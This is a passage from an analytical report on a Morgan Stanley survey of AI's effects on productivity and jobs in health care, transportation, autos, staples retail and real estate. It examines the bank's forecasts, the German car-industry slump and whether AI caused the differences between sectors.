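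They are also skewed toward successes. In the fourth quarter of 2025, only 30% of the North American companies that Morgan Stanley classes as adopters mentioned a measurable benefit from AI. A company whose AI project had disappointed would have little reason to mention it.

#### Health care

Claims coding is the clearest example of how AI might save time in health care. An AI system can read a patient's medical record and suggest codes for a human coder to check.

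UnitedHealth claimed that its system raised productivity by 73% for outpatient claims and 23% for hospital inpatients, compared with "prevailing solutions". These seem to be older coding software, in which case the gain over unaided human work would be even larger. The inpatient gain may be smaller because inpatient records are often longer and cover more conditions.

A 73% gain in one task has a much smaller effect on a whole company's productivity. If coders process 73% more claims an hour, each claim takes 42% less time (1 − 1/1.73). That would save about 2% of total working hours at a company where coding accounts for 5% of them. A company would have to save 11% of its working hours to reach the sector's apparent average gain of 12.3%. It would therefore need savings as large as UnitedHealth's on tasks that take up about a quarter of its hours.

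Elevance, another large American health insurer, said it used AI to cut its requests for patients' medical records by almost half. Insurers use these records to check whether claims are justified, and staff at hospitals and doctors' offices have to find and send them. Fewer requests would save Elevance time, but much of the saving would go to the hospitals and doctors, who might report it as their own productivity gain or not notice it.

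Scheduling works differently because it can increase the number of patients treated. Suppose a clinic has 20 appointments a day and two patients don't turn up. If an AI system predicts one of the absences and offers the slot to someone on the waiting list, the clinic treats 19 patients instead of 18. Output per worker rises by almost 6% that day without any change to anyone's job.

Measured effects on clinical work have been smaller than those the insurers claimed. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or a control group, and followed them for two months.

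Physicians with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those with DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The physicians used the software in only about 30% of their visits, so more regular use might have saved more time.

Even the better result falls far short of a 12.3% productivity gain. A doctor who spends two hours of a ten-hour day writing notes would save about 11 minutes, or 2% of the day. Health care companies also use AI for many other things, so the trial does not contradict the survey, but a company would need several savings of this size to reach a double-digit gain.

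#### Transportation

Freight companies spend a lot of staff time on check calls, in which they ask the outside carriers they hire where a truck is and when it will arrive. J.B. Hunt, an American trucking and logistics company, said it had automated 60% of its check calls. Each employee who handles loads can then manage more loads.

Route and load planning can also raise output without anyone working faster. A truck that drives 100,000 miles a year and runs empty for 20% of them carries freight for 80,000 miles. Better matching of trucks to loads might cut the empty share to 15%, which would add 5,000 loaded miles, or about 6%, with the same driver.

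Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) measured a similar effect in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, a study of Japanese taxi drivers using an AI tool that suggested routes with high predicted demand. The tool reduced the time drivers spent cruising for passengers, but only the less skilled drivers benefited, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and skilled drivers by 14%. The study is several years older than the Morgan Stanley survey and concerns a demand-forecasting tool, so it is a poor guide to what chatbots do for a freight company, but it does show that average productivity can rise even when some workers gain nothing.

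#### Autos

AI may help factories most by preventing waste. Byrd and colleagues describe predictive quality control, in which software analyzes data from production-line sensors and warns of defects before they occur. A plant that scraps or repairs fewer parts and stops its line less often makes more cars with the same number of workers.

None of the company statements about productivity that Morgan Stanley prints comes from a car maker. The closest is from RTX, an American aerospace and defense company, which said AI tools had helped it find bottlenecks and reduce rework on an air-to-air missile. Output on that program more than doubled over the first three quarters of 2025. RTX said only that AI "contributed" to this increase, and a rapidly expanding missile program has little in common with a car plant facing weak sales.

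#### Staples retail

Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* points to supply chains, product search and pricing at supermarkets and similar stores. investingLive (2025) mentions inventory management at Walmart and Target in its summary of an earlier study by the bank. A store that predicts demand more accurately throws away less food and has fewer empty shelves, so it sells more with the same staff.

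Much of the work in a supermarket is physical, such as stocking shelves, and sales-forecasting software cannot do it. The apparent gain of 11% to 12% would therefore have to come from a fairly small part of the workforce or from higher sales. Some of a chain's extra customers may have come from competitors, in which case the sector as a whole has gained much less than that chain.

#### Real estate

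Brokers and property managers can use AI to help lease properties, answer tenants' questions and deal with prospective buyers. CoStar, which runs property data services and listing websites, reported that people who used its AI search viewed 37% more listing pages per session, submitted 51% more leads after viewing a listing and were five times as likely to return within a week.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. CoStar does not appear to have assigned users to the tool at random, and people who try a new search tool may already be more serious about moving. A lead is also only an inquiry, so if 51% more people ask about the same apartment, the agent has more emails to answer but no more apartments to rent.

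That could explain why real estate came last for productivity, if its last place needs explaining. A gap this small may not.

### Why productivity gains need not mean job cuts

Real estate reported the smallest productivity gain and added 1% to its jobs. Autos lost the largest share of jobs in the survey, at 10%, but did not report the largest productivity gain. The figures do not support the conclusion that sectors cut jobs when AI makes them more productive.

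If every company kept its output the same and used its whole productivity gain to reduce staff, health care's 12.3% gain would eliminate 11% of its jobs. Real estate's 10.6% gain would eliminate 9.6%, a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points. In the survey, autos and real estate were 11 points apart on jobs, though their productivity gains differed by no more than 1.4 points.

Job changes also depend on output. The number of workers a company needs is its output divided by output per worker, so a company that becomes 11% more productive can keep all its staff if it also produces 11% more. Repeating the earlier output calculation for individual sectors gives a rough idea of how they differed.

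| Sector | Productivity gain (inferred) | Change in jobs | Implied change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 12.3% | About -3.7% (estimate) | About +8% |
| Autos | 11% to 12% | -10% | 0% to +1% |
| Real estate | 10.6% | +1% | About +12% |

On these figures, car makers and their suppliers used AI to produce about the same amount with fewer people, while real estate companies did more business with slightly more people. The calculation depends on the same uncertain definition of productivity as before, and it covers only changes that executives attributed to AI, not either sector's overall growth. But no plausible correction would make the two sectors' productivity figures differ enough to explain the gap in jobs.

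Whether a company can sell more depends on customer demand. A clinic with a long waiting list can fill any appointment that AI frees up. An insurer that codes claims faster does not receive more of them, so the time saved is more likely to reduce hiring or the use of outside contractors. Both belong to the health care group and could report the same productivity gain with opposite effects on jobs.

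Morgan Stanley's analysts expect this kind of split in several of the five sectors. Byrd and colleagues expect AI to help Uber mainly by cutting costs and Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, mainly by raising revenue. In health care, they expect mainly lower costs at UnitedHealth and mainly higher revenue at Apollo Hospitals. These are forecasts about individual shares, but they suggest that a sector's average combines companies using AI for different purposes.

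United Airlines told investors that it had 4% fewer management staff than a year earlier and planned to cut another 4% in 2026, crediting AI along with other changes to its processes. XPO, an American freight company, spent 48% less on outside transportation in the third quarter of 2025 because it was taking on work that it had previously paid outside truckers to do. It said that its AI tools had helped offset the added labor cost, so AI was only partly responsible for the fall.

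XPO's case also shows how a company can add jobs by taking work from another. If XPO's own drivers took over a contractor's routes, XPO would report new hires while the contractor lost work. A survey of executives would record that loss only if it included the contractor, and even then the contractor's executive might blame a lost customer and not mention AI.

Evidence from the United States suggests that higher output has been at least as important as cost cutting so far. In a column on the survey of American financial executives described earlier, Weitz reports that AI's productivity gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and demand, with small net effects on employment. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley's economists found that productivity had risen in American industries exposed to AI because output grew while employment stayed stable. They added that this pattern "may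 change as AI adoption picks up". That caution seems reasonable, because companies can keep all their staff while each worker produces more only if they find buyers for the extra output.

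## Did the results match what Morgan Stanley had forecast for each sector?

Only some of the survey results matched Morgan Stanley's forecasts. The bank had ranked real estate among the sectors with the most to gain from AI, but the sector came last for productivity. The bank had also expected AI to add jobs, but the five sectors together lost them. Its analysts did better with autos, which they expected to be among the European sectors where the most companies would cut staff.

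### Why the bank chose these five sectors

Byrd and colleagues describe the survey as a follow-up to an August 2025 study in which Morgan Stanley estimated what AI could be worth to the large American companies in the S&P 500.

Four of the five choices follow directly from that study. valley.town's *AI Adoption and the Future of Work* (2025), a Korean-language summary of it, lists staples retail, real estate, transportation and health care as the groups with the highest potential relative to profits.

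Autos was a less obvious choice. The bank's stock strategists included it in their list of promising sectors, according to Awesome Capital's *AI could create nearly $1T in annual value for S&P 500 companies* (2025). But that list also included software, capital goods and consumer services, none of which AlphaWise surveyed in the first round, and it omitted real estate.

### How the bank reached $920 billion

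Morgan Stanley estimated that full adoption of AI would be worth $920 billion a year to S&P 500 companies, after costs. About $490 billion would come from AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The other $430 billion would come from AI in physical machines, mainly humanoid robots.

The calculation for AI agents had five steps, by valley.town's account:

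1. The bank took data on which tasks people use AI for from the Anthropic Economic Index. The index matches about a million conversations with the chatbot Claude to a US Labor Department list of some 20,000 work tasks.
2. It grouped the tasks into occupations and estimated each company's mix of occupations from its job advertisements and from what the bank's analysts knew about it.
3. It multiplied the share of work that AI could automate by the company's number of employees and their median pay.
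4. It subtracted the cost of the AI, which it assumed would be 5% of the benefit.
5. It divided the result by the pre-tax earnings that analysts expected for 2026.

For robots, the bank used its own research on which occupations humanoids could take over. It assumed a robot would cost $5 an hour, compared with an average of $36 for an American factory worker.

The estimate counts the pay for any time AI frees up, whether the company cuts the job or gives the worker other tasks. The bank considers the estimate conservative, because workers might use the time for something more valuable and AI will keep improving.

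Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a task may still do most of it, and the assumed $5 an hour is very cheap for a robot that few companies have tried. Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to the mix of jobs at a company, because a supermarket that replaces half its cashiers every year will advertise for cashiers far more often than for accountants.

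### Why thin profits put a sector near the top

The $920 billion equals 28% of the S&P 500's expected 2026 pre-tax earnings and 41% of what its companies spend on pay, according to *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year* (Lichtenberg, 2025). In staples retail, real estate and transportation, the potential benefit exceeded 100% of earnings. Health care and autos ranked lower but still stood out.

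A figure above 100% mostly reflects large payrolls and thin profits, so it doesn't mean AI would transform these sectors more than any others. Stephen Byrd, who led the research, says in Morgan Stanley's podcast episode *Future of Work* (2025) that he had expected high-tech sectors to have the highest figures. Instead, labor-intensive businesses with low profit per employee had the highest, and high-tech sectors had some of the lowest.

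An invented example shows how this happens. Both companies below have 1,000 employees.

| | Supermarket chain | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Total payroll | $40 million | $200 million |
| Share of pay that AI could save | 15% | 30% |
| Saving per worker | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Total saving | $6 million | $60 million |
| Pre-tax earnings | $5 million | $600 million |
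| Saving as a share of earnings | 120% | 10% |

AI saves the chip designer ten times as much per worker as it saves the supermarket chain, yet the chain ranks far higher. If the chain's earnings fell to $2.5 million in a bad year, its potential would double to 240% of earnings, even though AI could save it no more than before.

The bank's totals imply that S&P 500 companies spend about $2.2 trillion on pay and expected to earn about $3.3 trillion before tax. If AI saved 41% of pay in every sector, the benefit would exceed 100% of earnings in any sector whose payroll was more than about 2.4 times its earnings.

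This ranking is useful to an investor because a small saving can greatly increase the profits of a company that earns very little. It is much less useful for predicting which sector's workers will become more productive.

### Real estate's high potential and small gain

Real estate is the clearest case of a high forecast and a low result. In September 2025, Morgan Stanley put it among the top three sectors and said AI could automate 37% of its tasks. In the survey a month later, real estate executives reported the smallest productivity gain of the five sectors, apparently 10.6%.

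These results are compatible. The August estimate is an upper limit on the annual benefit that companies might reach once they had fully adopted AI, and the bank warned that this would probably take many years. The survey result is the change that executives reported over a single year.

If a property manager saved 37% of its working hours and did the same amount of business, its output per hour would rise by 59% (1 / 0.63 ≈ 1.59). A gain of 10.6% requires saving only about a quarter as many hours, though even that would be surprisingly fast for one year.

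Nearly half of the $920 billion also depends on robots. The common uses of AI that American companies reported in the survey were all software, so little of the gain from robots could have appeared in companies' 2025 results.

The bank's short-term forecast was also modest. Byrd and colleagues expected AI to add 0.3 percentage points to the S&P 500's net profit margin in 2026. For a company with a 13% margin, that would raise profits by about 2%, compared with the 28% of earnings the bank associated with full adoption.

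The forecast also measured AI's savings relative to earnings, while the survey results cover productivity and jobs. If AI saved both companies in the invented example 2% of their payroll, they would report about the same productivity gain, but the saving would equal 16% of the supermarket chain's earnings and less than 1% of the chip designer's. A fair test of the August ranking would therefore look at profits.

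The 37% figure is a poor match for the surveyed sector in any case, because it covers real estate investment trusts, which the sector in the AlphaWise survey excludes. The figure first appeared in Morgan Stanley's *How AI Is Reshaping Real Estate* (2025), a study of 162 real estate investment trusts and commercial real estate firms with combined labor costs of $92 billion. Automating 37% of that work would save the $34 billion a year that the bank projected for 2030.

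The survey includes brokers and property services firms, for which the July study found the most potential, a possible 34% increase in operating cash flow. So the survey's low result is not simply due to leaving out the most promising companies.

Real estate's 37% also looks unexceptional next to the 41% of pay that AI could save across the S&P 500. The two numbers come from different calculations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that real estate ranked near the top mainly because its profits were small relative to its payroll. The S&P 500 also had only two companies in this group in 2025, CoStar and the property services firm CBRE, so the sector's ranking depended heavily on both.

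### Which companies the analysts saw using AI

In the December 2025 survey, the bank's analysts also classified each company by how AI affected it. Pure adopters use AI to improve their own operations, enablers supply AI or inputs such as chips, and some companies do both. The table shows the results for the five sectors next to the earlier estimate of their potential.

| Sector | Potential relative to earnings | Pure adopters | All adopters, including those that also supply AI | Productivity gain in the survey |
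|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | High | 65% | 75% | Largest |
| Transportation | Over 100% | 49% | 50% | In between |
| Staples retail | Over 100% | 38% | 53% | In between |
| Autos | High | 15% | 37% | In between |
| Real estate | Over 100% | 7% | 8% | Smallest |

Autos had few pure adopters partly because another 22% of its companies both used and supplied AI. Hyundai Motor is one of these.

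In real estate, by contrast, the analysts saw very little adoption of any kind. Only about six of the 85 companies were pure adopters. The analysts considered 38% of the sector protected from disruption by AI and called 22% wildcards, meaning AI could help or harm them. For another 32% they answered "don't know", the highest share of any of the 25 industry groups.

These answers conflict less with the August estimate than they appear to. The estimate started from the tasks workers do, and a property manager's office has plenty of emails, leases and invoices that AI could handle. The analysts instead judged whether each company was actually using AI, and many had seen no sign of it.

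The classification fits the survey better than the August ranking does, at least at the extremes. Health care had the most adopters and the largest productivity gain, while real estate had the fewest adopters and the smallest gain. This may be a coincidence, because the gap in productivity was small enough to be chance. AlphaWise also interviewed only companies that had already used AI for a year, so having few adopters in a sector should not have lowered its average gain.

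### Which companies the analysts expected to cut staff

The analysts expected that, over the next 12 to 24 months, AI would shrink the workforce at 664 companies, enlarge it at 102 and leave it about the same at 2,828.

Europe stood out, with job cuts expected at 37% of companies, against 14% in North America. Weighting companies by their stock market value raises these figures to 42% and 25%. It also raises the share of North American companies expected to add staff from 3% to about 18%, while the European share stays close to zero.

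That agrees with the survey, in which American companies had a net gain of jobs and British and German companies had net losses. The forecast for Japan does not match the survey, since the analysts expected only 13% of Japanese companies to shrink, slightly fewer than in North America, while Japanese executives reported a net job loss of 7%.

Byrd and colleagues found that the job cuts expected in Europe were concentrated in banks and in industries with long-standing problems, such as autos, chemicals and consumer staples. Autos also had the largest net job loss in the survey, so this forecast looks accurate.

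The forecasts weren't independent predictions, though. AlphaWise had interviewed the executives in October, two months before the analysts gave their answers, and some analysts may have known the results. The forecasts also count companies rather than jobs, so a car maker that cuts 1% of its staff counts the same as one that cuts 20%.

The analysts' forecast period runs from December 2026 at the earliest to December 2027, so it is too soon to check their forecasts against what companies did.

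### The jobs that AI was supposed to add

Morgan Stanley wrote in September 2025 that AI "could have a net positive effect on employment growth". Heather Berger, an economist at the bank, expected significant employment in entirely new professions. After the survey, the bank called the 4% net loss "an unexpected outcome", and Byrd said its size had surprised the researchers.

The surprise is a little odd, because the bank had valued AI mainly by the pay it could save. Both forecasts could be right only if companies used much of the freed time to produce more, or if new jobs appeared elsewhere. Byrd had told Axios in August that some companies would reduce headcount and others would move employees to more valuable work (*AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds*, 2025).

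Axios also reported that the reductions might come from not replacing people who leave, rather than large layoffs. This was one of the more accurate forecasts, since unfilled positions slightly outnumbered eliminated ones in the survey.

The survey does not refute the forecast of job growth, because Berger described the long-term effect on the whole economy, while the survey covers one year in five sectors that the bank chose for their exposure to AI. New professions may well begin at companies that AlphaWise had no reason to interview.

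The bank kept its long-term view after the survey. Byrd and colleagues point out that programmers' share of American employment grew in the 1990s while that of secretaries and bookkeepers shrank, and they expect AI to change the mix of jobs similarly. Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune in February 2026, doubts that this history applies to systems that replace thinking. If a company can expand with a largely automated workforce, it has little reason to hire again. The survey is weak evidence for either side, since companies hired heavily but still lost jobs overall.

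### What the bank told investors to do

Morgan Stanley's first recommendation after the survey was to favor industries with outsized potential, and it again named staples retail, real estate and transportation. Those picks came from its August estimate, but the survey's productivity ranking put health care first and real estate last.

The bank also advised investors to check how well companies turned AI savings into profits, review AI adoption across their portfolios, and watch staffing and education companies that might benefit from retraining. But two weeks later, Fletcher warned that AI could slow the growth of staffing firms by displacing workers. A staffing firm might sell more training while placing fewer temporary workers, so investors would need to know which effect was larger.

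The bank saw job cuts as positive for European shares. Fletcher said the companies cutting headcount most had outperformed those hiring more actively, which suggested to her that investors were rewarding efficiency.

This is weak evidence that cutting jobs because of AI pays off. Byrd and colleagues trace the same pattern back to 1990, long before companies had today's AI tools. They also omit the past two years of the headcount measure for some highly profitable industries, such as defense. If defense companies were hiring while their shares rose, leaving them out would make job cuts look more rewarding than they were.

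By July 2026 the bank was recommending a shift toward companies that use AI, citing its finding that 25% of S&P 500 companies had reported measurable benefits from AI in the second quarter, up from 14% a year earlier. The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* argues that the recommendation relies on what companies say on earnings calls, and that independent evidence is less favorable.

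*Investing in AI*, from Morgan Stanley's online brokerage E*TRADE, suggests choosing companies with large amounts of structured work, their own data and managers willing to redesign how people work. Those qualities vary a great deal within a sector, so an investor following this advice could buy shares in one supermarket chain and avoid another.

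## Did AI cause the differences between sectors?

AI probably explains only part of the differences between sectors. The clearest reason for doubt is that car makers and suppliers in the UK and Germany reported losing a net 13% of their jobs to AI in 12 months, while employment in the German car industry fell by only 6.3% from all causes over almost the same period.

Fletcher said this result might reflect "persistent sales weakness" as well as cost cutting driven by AI. In Morgan Stanley's summary, Byrd says it is too early to say definitively that AI is one of the main forces behind recent changes in the wider job market.

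### The slump in the German car industry

German car makers and parts suppliers employed 721,400 people at the end of September 2025, 48,700 fewer than a year earlier, according to official figures reported by Reuters. The survey covered almost the same 12 months. German manufacturing as a whole lost 2.2% of its jobs, about a third of the car industry's rate.

The decline continued after the survey. The German car industry lost 42,300 jobs, or 5.8%, in the year to June 2026, according to *Stellenabbau in der Automobilindustrie* by the federal statistics office (Statistisches Bundesamt). That left the industry with its smallest workforce since 2005. Parts makers lost 7.6% of their jobs and makers of vehicles and engines lost 6.1%, according to *德国汽车工业就业人数降至2005年以来最低水平*, a Chinese news report on the same data by 马 (2026). Both figures are well below 13%.

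The Federal Employment Agency's *Employment in the manufacturing sector fell by 177,000* (2026) also reports a similar fall, with 52,000 fewer jobs in vehicle and parts manufacturing at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Manufacturing as a whole lost 177,000 jobs, while employment across the German economy fell by 108,000, so employers outside manufacturing must have added about 69,000 jobs.

That increase matters because the other four sectors in the survey are mostly services. German car jobs fell by about 6% while jobs outside manufacturing rose slightly, a gap of just over six percentage points. In the survey, European autos did about 6.5 points worse than staples retail, health care and real estate. The slump could therefore explain the whole gap in the survey, but only if executives blamed nearly all of the slump on AI.

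### The reasons car companies gave

Volkswagen said in September 2026 that it would cut another 50,000 jobs, bringing its planned total to 100,000 by the end of the decade. The Straits Times' *Car giant Volkswagen says cutting 100,000 jobs by end of decade* (2026) describes the cuts, about 15% of the company's staff, as the largest restructuring in the history of the car industry. Volkswagen's cuts are planned over several years, whereas the average European car company in the survey reported losing nearly as large a share of its staff to AI alone in one year.

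In its announcement, Volkswagen Group blamed global competition, shifting demand and "technological change in the automotive industry". It also said its European factories could build over 500,000 more vehicles than it could sell. The announcement does not mention AI. "Technological change" might include it, but in the car industry the phrase more often means electric motors and vehicle software.

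Volkswagen's finances make these reasons believable. McHugh (2026), in *‘Much better than feared outcome’*, reports that the company's profit fell by 31% in the first half of 2026, even though it sold more cars outside China than a year earlier. The Chinese car market had shrunk by more than 20%, and the United States had raised tariffs on European cars.

Bosch, a large German parts supplier, expects to cut about 13,000 jobs by the end of 2030 to help close a cost gap of €2.5 billion a year. It says falling demand has left it with too many people in administration, sales, development and production. It plans to cut 3,500 jobs at its Feuerbach plant in Stuttgart, which mostly makes diesel components. Diesel's market share is shrinking worldwide. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks restructuring, counts 8,610 of the job losses at five German sites and lists competition, tariffs and weak demand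 among the causes.

Bosch mentions AI as a way to raise productivity in manufacturing and engineering. It lists this alongside cheaper materials and lower investment, then says that job cuts are unavoidable "in addition". A Bosch executive answering AlphaWise's questions could reasonably have attributed none of the cuts to AI, or many of them.

Other German car makers were cutting jobs too. Clean Energy Wire's *German car industry sheds 42,300 jobs in a year amid Chinese competition* mentions 9,000 planned cuts at Porsche and a report of up to 8,000 at BMW. It describes an industry struggling with cheaper Chinese electric cars and an uneven shift away from gasoline and diesel.

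Companies may not give the real reasons for job cuts. Employee representatives hold half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, so its managers may find it easier to blame Chinese rivals than AI. Most of the announced cuts also fall after the survey period. But a diesel plant with too few orders would have lost jobs even without AI.

### Can 13% and 6.3% both be right?

The 13% figure covers both Germany and the UK. If the two countries counted equally and German car companies lost 6.3%, British ones would need to have lost almost 20% to AI for the average to reach 13%. The survey's margin of error could explain part of the difference, but even a true loss of 8.5%, at the low end of the earlier estimate, would exceed the official German decline.

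The two figures also measure different things. If the survey weighted small and large companies equally, a group of small suppliers in serious trouble could have raised its average without much effect on the official total. If executives counted only AI-related recruits as new hires, their companies may have hired other people whom the survey missed. This second explanation seems weak, because an industry with too many factories probably isn't hiring much.

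A better explanation might be that AlphaWise interviewed only companies using AI. Morgan Stanley's analysts classed 37% of the auto companies they follow worldwide as adopters. If such companies employed 37% of German car workers, a 13% loss among them would remove 4.8% of the industry's jobs, which fits within the official 6.3% loss.

But AI would then be responsible for about three-quarters of the decline. Tariffs, Chinese competition and the fall in diesel sales would together have eliminated only 1.5% of the industry's jobs, which is hard to believe. The true share of workers at companies using AI is also likely to be higher, because the biggest employers are the most likely to have tried it. If it were 60%, job losses from AI alone would be 7.8%, more than the industry's total decline.

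The most likely explanation is that some executives blamed AI for job losses that the slump would have caused anyway. The official figures cannot show how many such losses there were, and they do not cover British car companies.

The slump could also have inflated the sector's productivity gain. Suppose a parts maker has 1,000 workers but only enough orders to keep 900 busy. If it lays off the other 100 and makes the same number of parts, its output per worker rises by 11%, even if it doesn't use AI. That is about the gain auto executives apparently reported.

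Morgan Stanley's own economists describe a milder version of this in the report by Byrd and colleagues. Euro-area manufacturers kept more workers than they needed when activity fell in 2022 and 2023. Productivity was recovering by late 2025 because they could meet rising demand with their existing staff, so the economists think the improvement has been mostly cyclical so far.

But a slump in Germany cannot explain the whole autos result, because car companies in the United States, Japan and Australia also seem to have lost about 8% of their jobs on average. Tariffs and Chinese competition may also have hurt some of these companies, but the German figures are not evidence of that.

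### Company size

Company size is another possible explanation, since companies with fewer than 50 employees had a net job gain of 4% and those with 501 to 1,000 had a net loss of 15%. This probably improved the job figures for real estate, which has many small brokers and property managers, and worsened those for autos, where small companies are less common. As calculated earlier, the two sectors would need extremely different mixes of company sizes to explain the whole 11-point gap between them.

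Differences between sectors could also explain some of the differences between company sizes. If many of the companies with 501 to 1,000 employees were car suppliers, that group's results might reflect the car industry's problems. But its 15% loss is worse than the average for any of the five sectors, and the smallest companies' 4% gain is better than any sector's average. The mix of sectors alone is unlikely to produce such extreme results, so size probably had its own effect, unless chance played a large part.

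That still does not mean AI affects small companies differently. Small companies that fail aren't around to answer surveys, and those that survive and have money to spend on AI are more likely to be growing. Also, a company with ten employees cannot cut 4% of its staff, because the smallest possible cut is one person, or 10%. Many such companies will report no change.

The differences by company size are also hard to attribute mainly to AI. The bank found the highest net job loss at companies with 501 to 1,000 employees, so larger companies did better. If AI were the main cause, one would expect losses to keep rising with size or to level off, because a company with 5,000 employees has more clerical work to automate and usually more money to spend on doing it.

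Morgan Stanley could remove much of this uncertainty by recalculating each sector's average as if all five had the same mix of company sizes. If autos still came last by a wide margin, company size would not explain the gap.

### What the sample leaves out

Byrd said the results "likely represent the worst-case scenario" for jobs, because every company surveyed already used AI. Adding companies that don't use it would probably bring the 4% loss closer to zero. It would change the ranking of sectors only if the difference between AI users and other companies varies by sector.

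AI users may well differ from other companies more in some sectors than in others. Morgan Stanley's analysts classed 75% of health care companies as adopters of some kind, but only 8% of real estate companies. Users are fairly typical of their sector when most companies use AI, but when few do, they may be unusually ambitious companies that would be hiring anyway. For example, a fast-growing property company that buys an AI tool and opens three new offices will look like evidence that AI creates jobs.

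This might explain real estate's 1% gain, but it fits poorly with the results from the UK and Germany, where real estate companies using AI lost 6% to 7% of their jobs. For the explanation to hold, the ambitious companies would have to be concentrated in the other three countries, or conditions in the UK and Germany would have to be bad enough to outweigh those companies' growth.

In autos the bias could work in the opposite direction, because companies in trouble may turn to AI to save money. Justin Moy, who runs a British mortgage broker, said in the Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal that the rising cost of employing people was pushing smaller businesses toward AI and outsourcing. If weak sales lead a company both to buy AI tools and to cut staff, the two will appear together in a survey of AI users even if the tools replaced nobody.

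Job losses from AI could also exceed the "worst case", because the survey doesn't count jobs lost at companies that don't use AI when they lose business to competitors that do.

### Which cuts do executives blame on AI?

Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, argued in January 2026 that businesses were attributing many job cuts to AI when they were ordinary restructuring. It called the evidence of disruption "patchy" and did not think companies were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, as ITPro reported.

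ITPro's examples are weak evidence that companies use AI as an excuse for job cuts. Atlassian, a software company, denied that its recent cuts had anything to do with AI, and Amazon attributed its own to reducing bureaucracy. These examples are better evidence that companies cut jobs for other reasons.

Stock markets give executives a reason to cut staff and to describe the cuts as progress. As mentioned earlier, shares of the European companies cutting the most staff outperform. Byrd and colleagues give this pattern a Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, of 0.61 since 1990 and 2.14 over the past two years, though it was negative from 1990 to 1992.

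Volkswagen's shares rose by 6% the day after its board approved the cuts. According to McHugh, Deutsche Bank analysts thought the decision might encourage other German manufacturers to make similar cuts. Volkswagen's plan did not mention AI, which suggests that investors value lower costs whatever the stated reason. Executives therefore have a strong incentive to cut jobs but a weaker one to falsely attribute the cuts to AI.

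That incentive should be even weaker in a survey that does not name its participants, because an executive cannot raise a share price with a confidential answer. Most companies with fewer than 50 employees also have no traded shares. But an executive who has told the board that AI would pay for itself may believe it, and may tell AlphaWise the same thing.

Companies' statements to investors suggest that AI is a minor factor. Byrd and colleagues searched transcripts of European companies' calls and meetings and found that mentions of AI in connection with headcount had risen sharply but were still rare compared with mentions of headcount reduction in general. The transcripts are a loose check on the survey because they cover listed companies in every industry, including many that have barely started using AI.

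Rebecca Hinds, who heads a research institute at the workplace AI company Glean, told ITPro that executives were treating early investment in AI as permission to cut staff, often before it had produced productivity gains. She thought British boards were especially likely to cut staff before measuring the results.

If Hinds is right, the survey could record executives' decisions accurately and still be misleading about the technology. For example, a company might eliminate 50 customer service jobs because it expects a chatbot to do the work, but the chatbot fails and customers wait longer. The executive would be correct to tell AlphaWise that the company cut 50 jobs because of AI, even though AI had not done the work of any of those employees.

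British executives reported an average productivity gain of 11.5%, which seems to contradict her. But that number is their own estimate, and executives who cut jobs before measuring productivity would not have a reliable one.

Unfilled positions, which made up about half of the survey's gross job loss, are especially hard to attribute to a single cause. German manufacturing employment has been shrinking since 2019, mainly because companies hire fewer people and refill vacant positions less often, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Die Lage der Industriebeschäftigung im Strukturwandel*. The decline began about three years before the release of ChatGPT. An executive who has just bought an AI system and leaves a job empty while orders are weak could truthfully cite either AI or weak orders as the reason.

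### How far does the wording of the question help?

The best reply to the skeptics is that AlphaWise asked specifically about AI, and executives reported new hires as well as job losses. An executive looking for an excuse for layoffs has no obvious reason to report new hires equal to 18% of the company's positions. American executives reported a net gain in jobs. So the executives were probably doing more than blaming AI for layoffs.

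The differences in hiring are weaker evidence that AI caused the gaps between countries or sectors. Britain and the United States differed widely on jobs but only slightly on productivity, and so did autos and real estate. If AI helped these groups about equally, something else, such as labor costs or customer demand, must have determined whether their workforces grew or shrank.

To report AI's effects, executives also need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose two suppliers each have 1,000 workers, and AI lets each produce the same output with 900. The first supplier's orders rise by 11%, so it keeps everyone. The second supplier's orders stay flat, so it cuts 100 jobs. Its executive can truthfully say that AI eliminated those jobs, since without AI the company would still need all 1,000 workers. But the difference in employment between the two suppliers comes entirely from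 their orders.

AI and weak sales can both explain the same job cuts in autos. AI may have made some cuts possible, while weak sales led companies to make them. Companies asked only about AI will attribute those cuts to AI, even though they would attribute many of them to weak sales if asked about that instead.

### A comparison that would isolate AI's effect

To measure AI's effect, a researcher would compare companies that adopted AI with similar companies in the same sector and country that didn't, before and after the first group adopted it. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without AI.

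The table uses invented numbers for two sectors in one country.

| | Car suppliers | Property managers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in jobs at companies using AI | -10% | +1% |
| Change in jobs at similar companies without AI | -8% | +3% |
| Estimated effect of AI | -2 points | -2 points |

If the car suppliers using AI started with 50,000 workers, their 10% decline was a loss of 5,000 jobs. The 8% decline at companies without AI suggests that 4,000 of those jobs would have gone anyway and that AI caused the loss of the other 1,000, or 2% of the original workforce.

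The property managers using AI added jobs, but they would have added more without it. AI had the same effect in both sectors, yet they look 11 points apart, as autos and real estate do in the survey. The real figures could be quite different. If car suppliers without AI had lost only 1% of their jobs, AI's estimated effect would be nine points, and the survey's autos result would look much more accurate.

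To answer AlphaWise's question, each executive in effect has to do this subtraction mentally. At one of the invented car suppliers, an executive who did it perfectly would report a 2% loss, while one who just remembered how many people had left since the company started using AI would report 10%.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers usually check this by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years. If the car suppliers that later adopted AI were already shrinking one point a year faster than the others, the estimated effect for one year would fall from two points to one.

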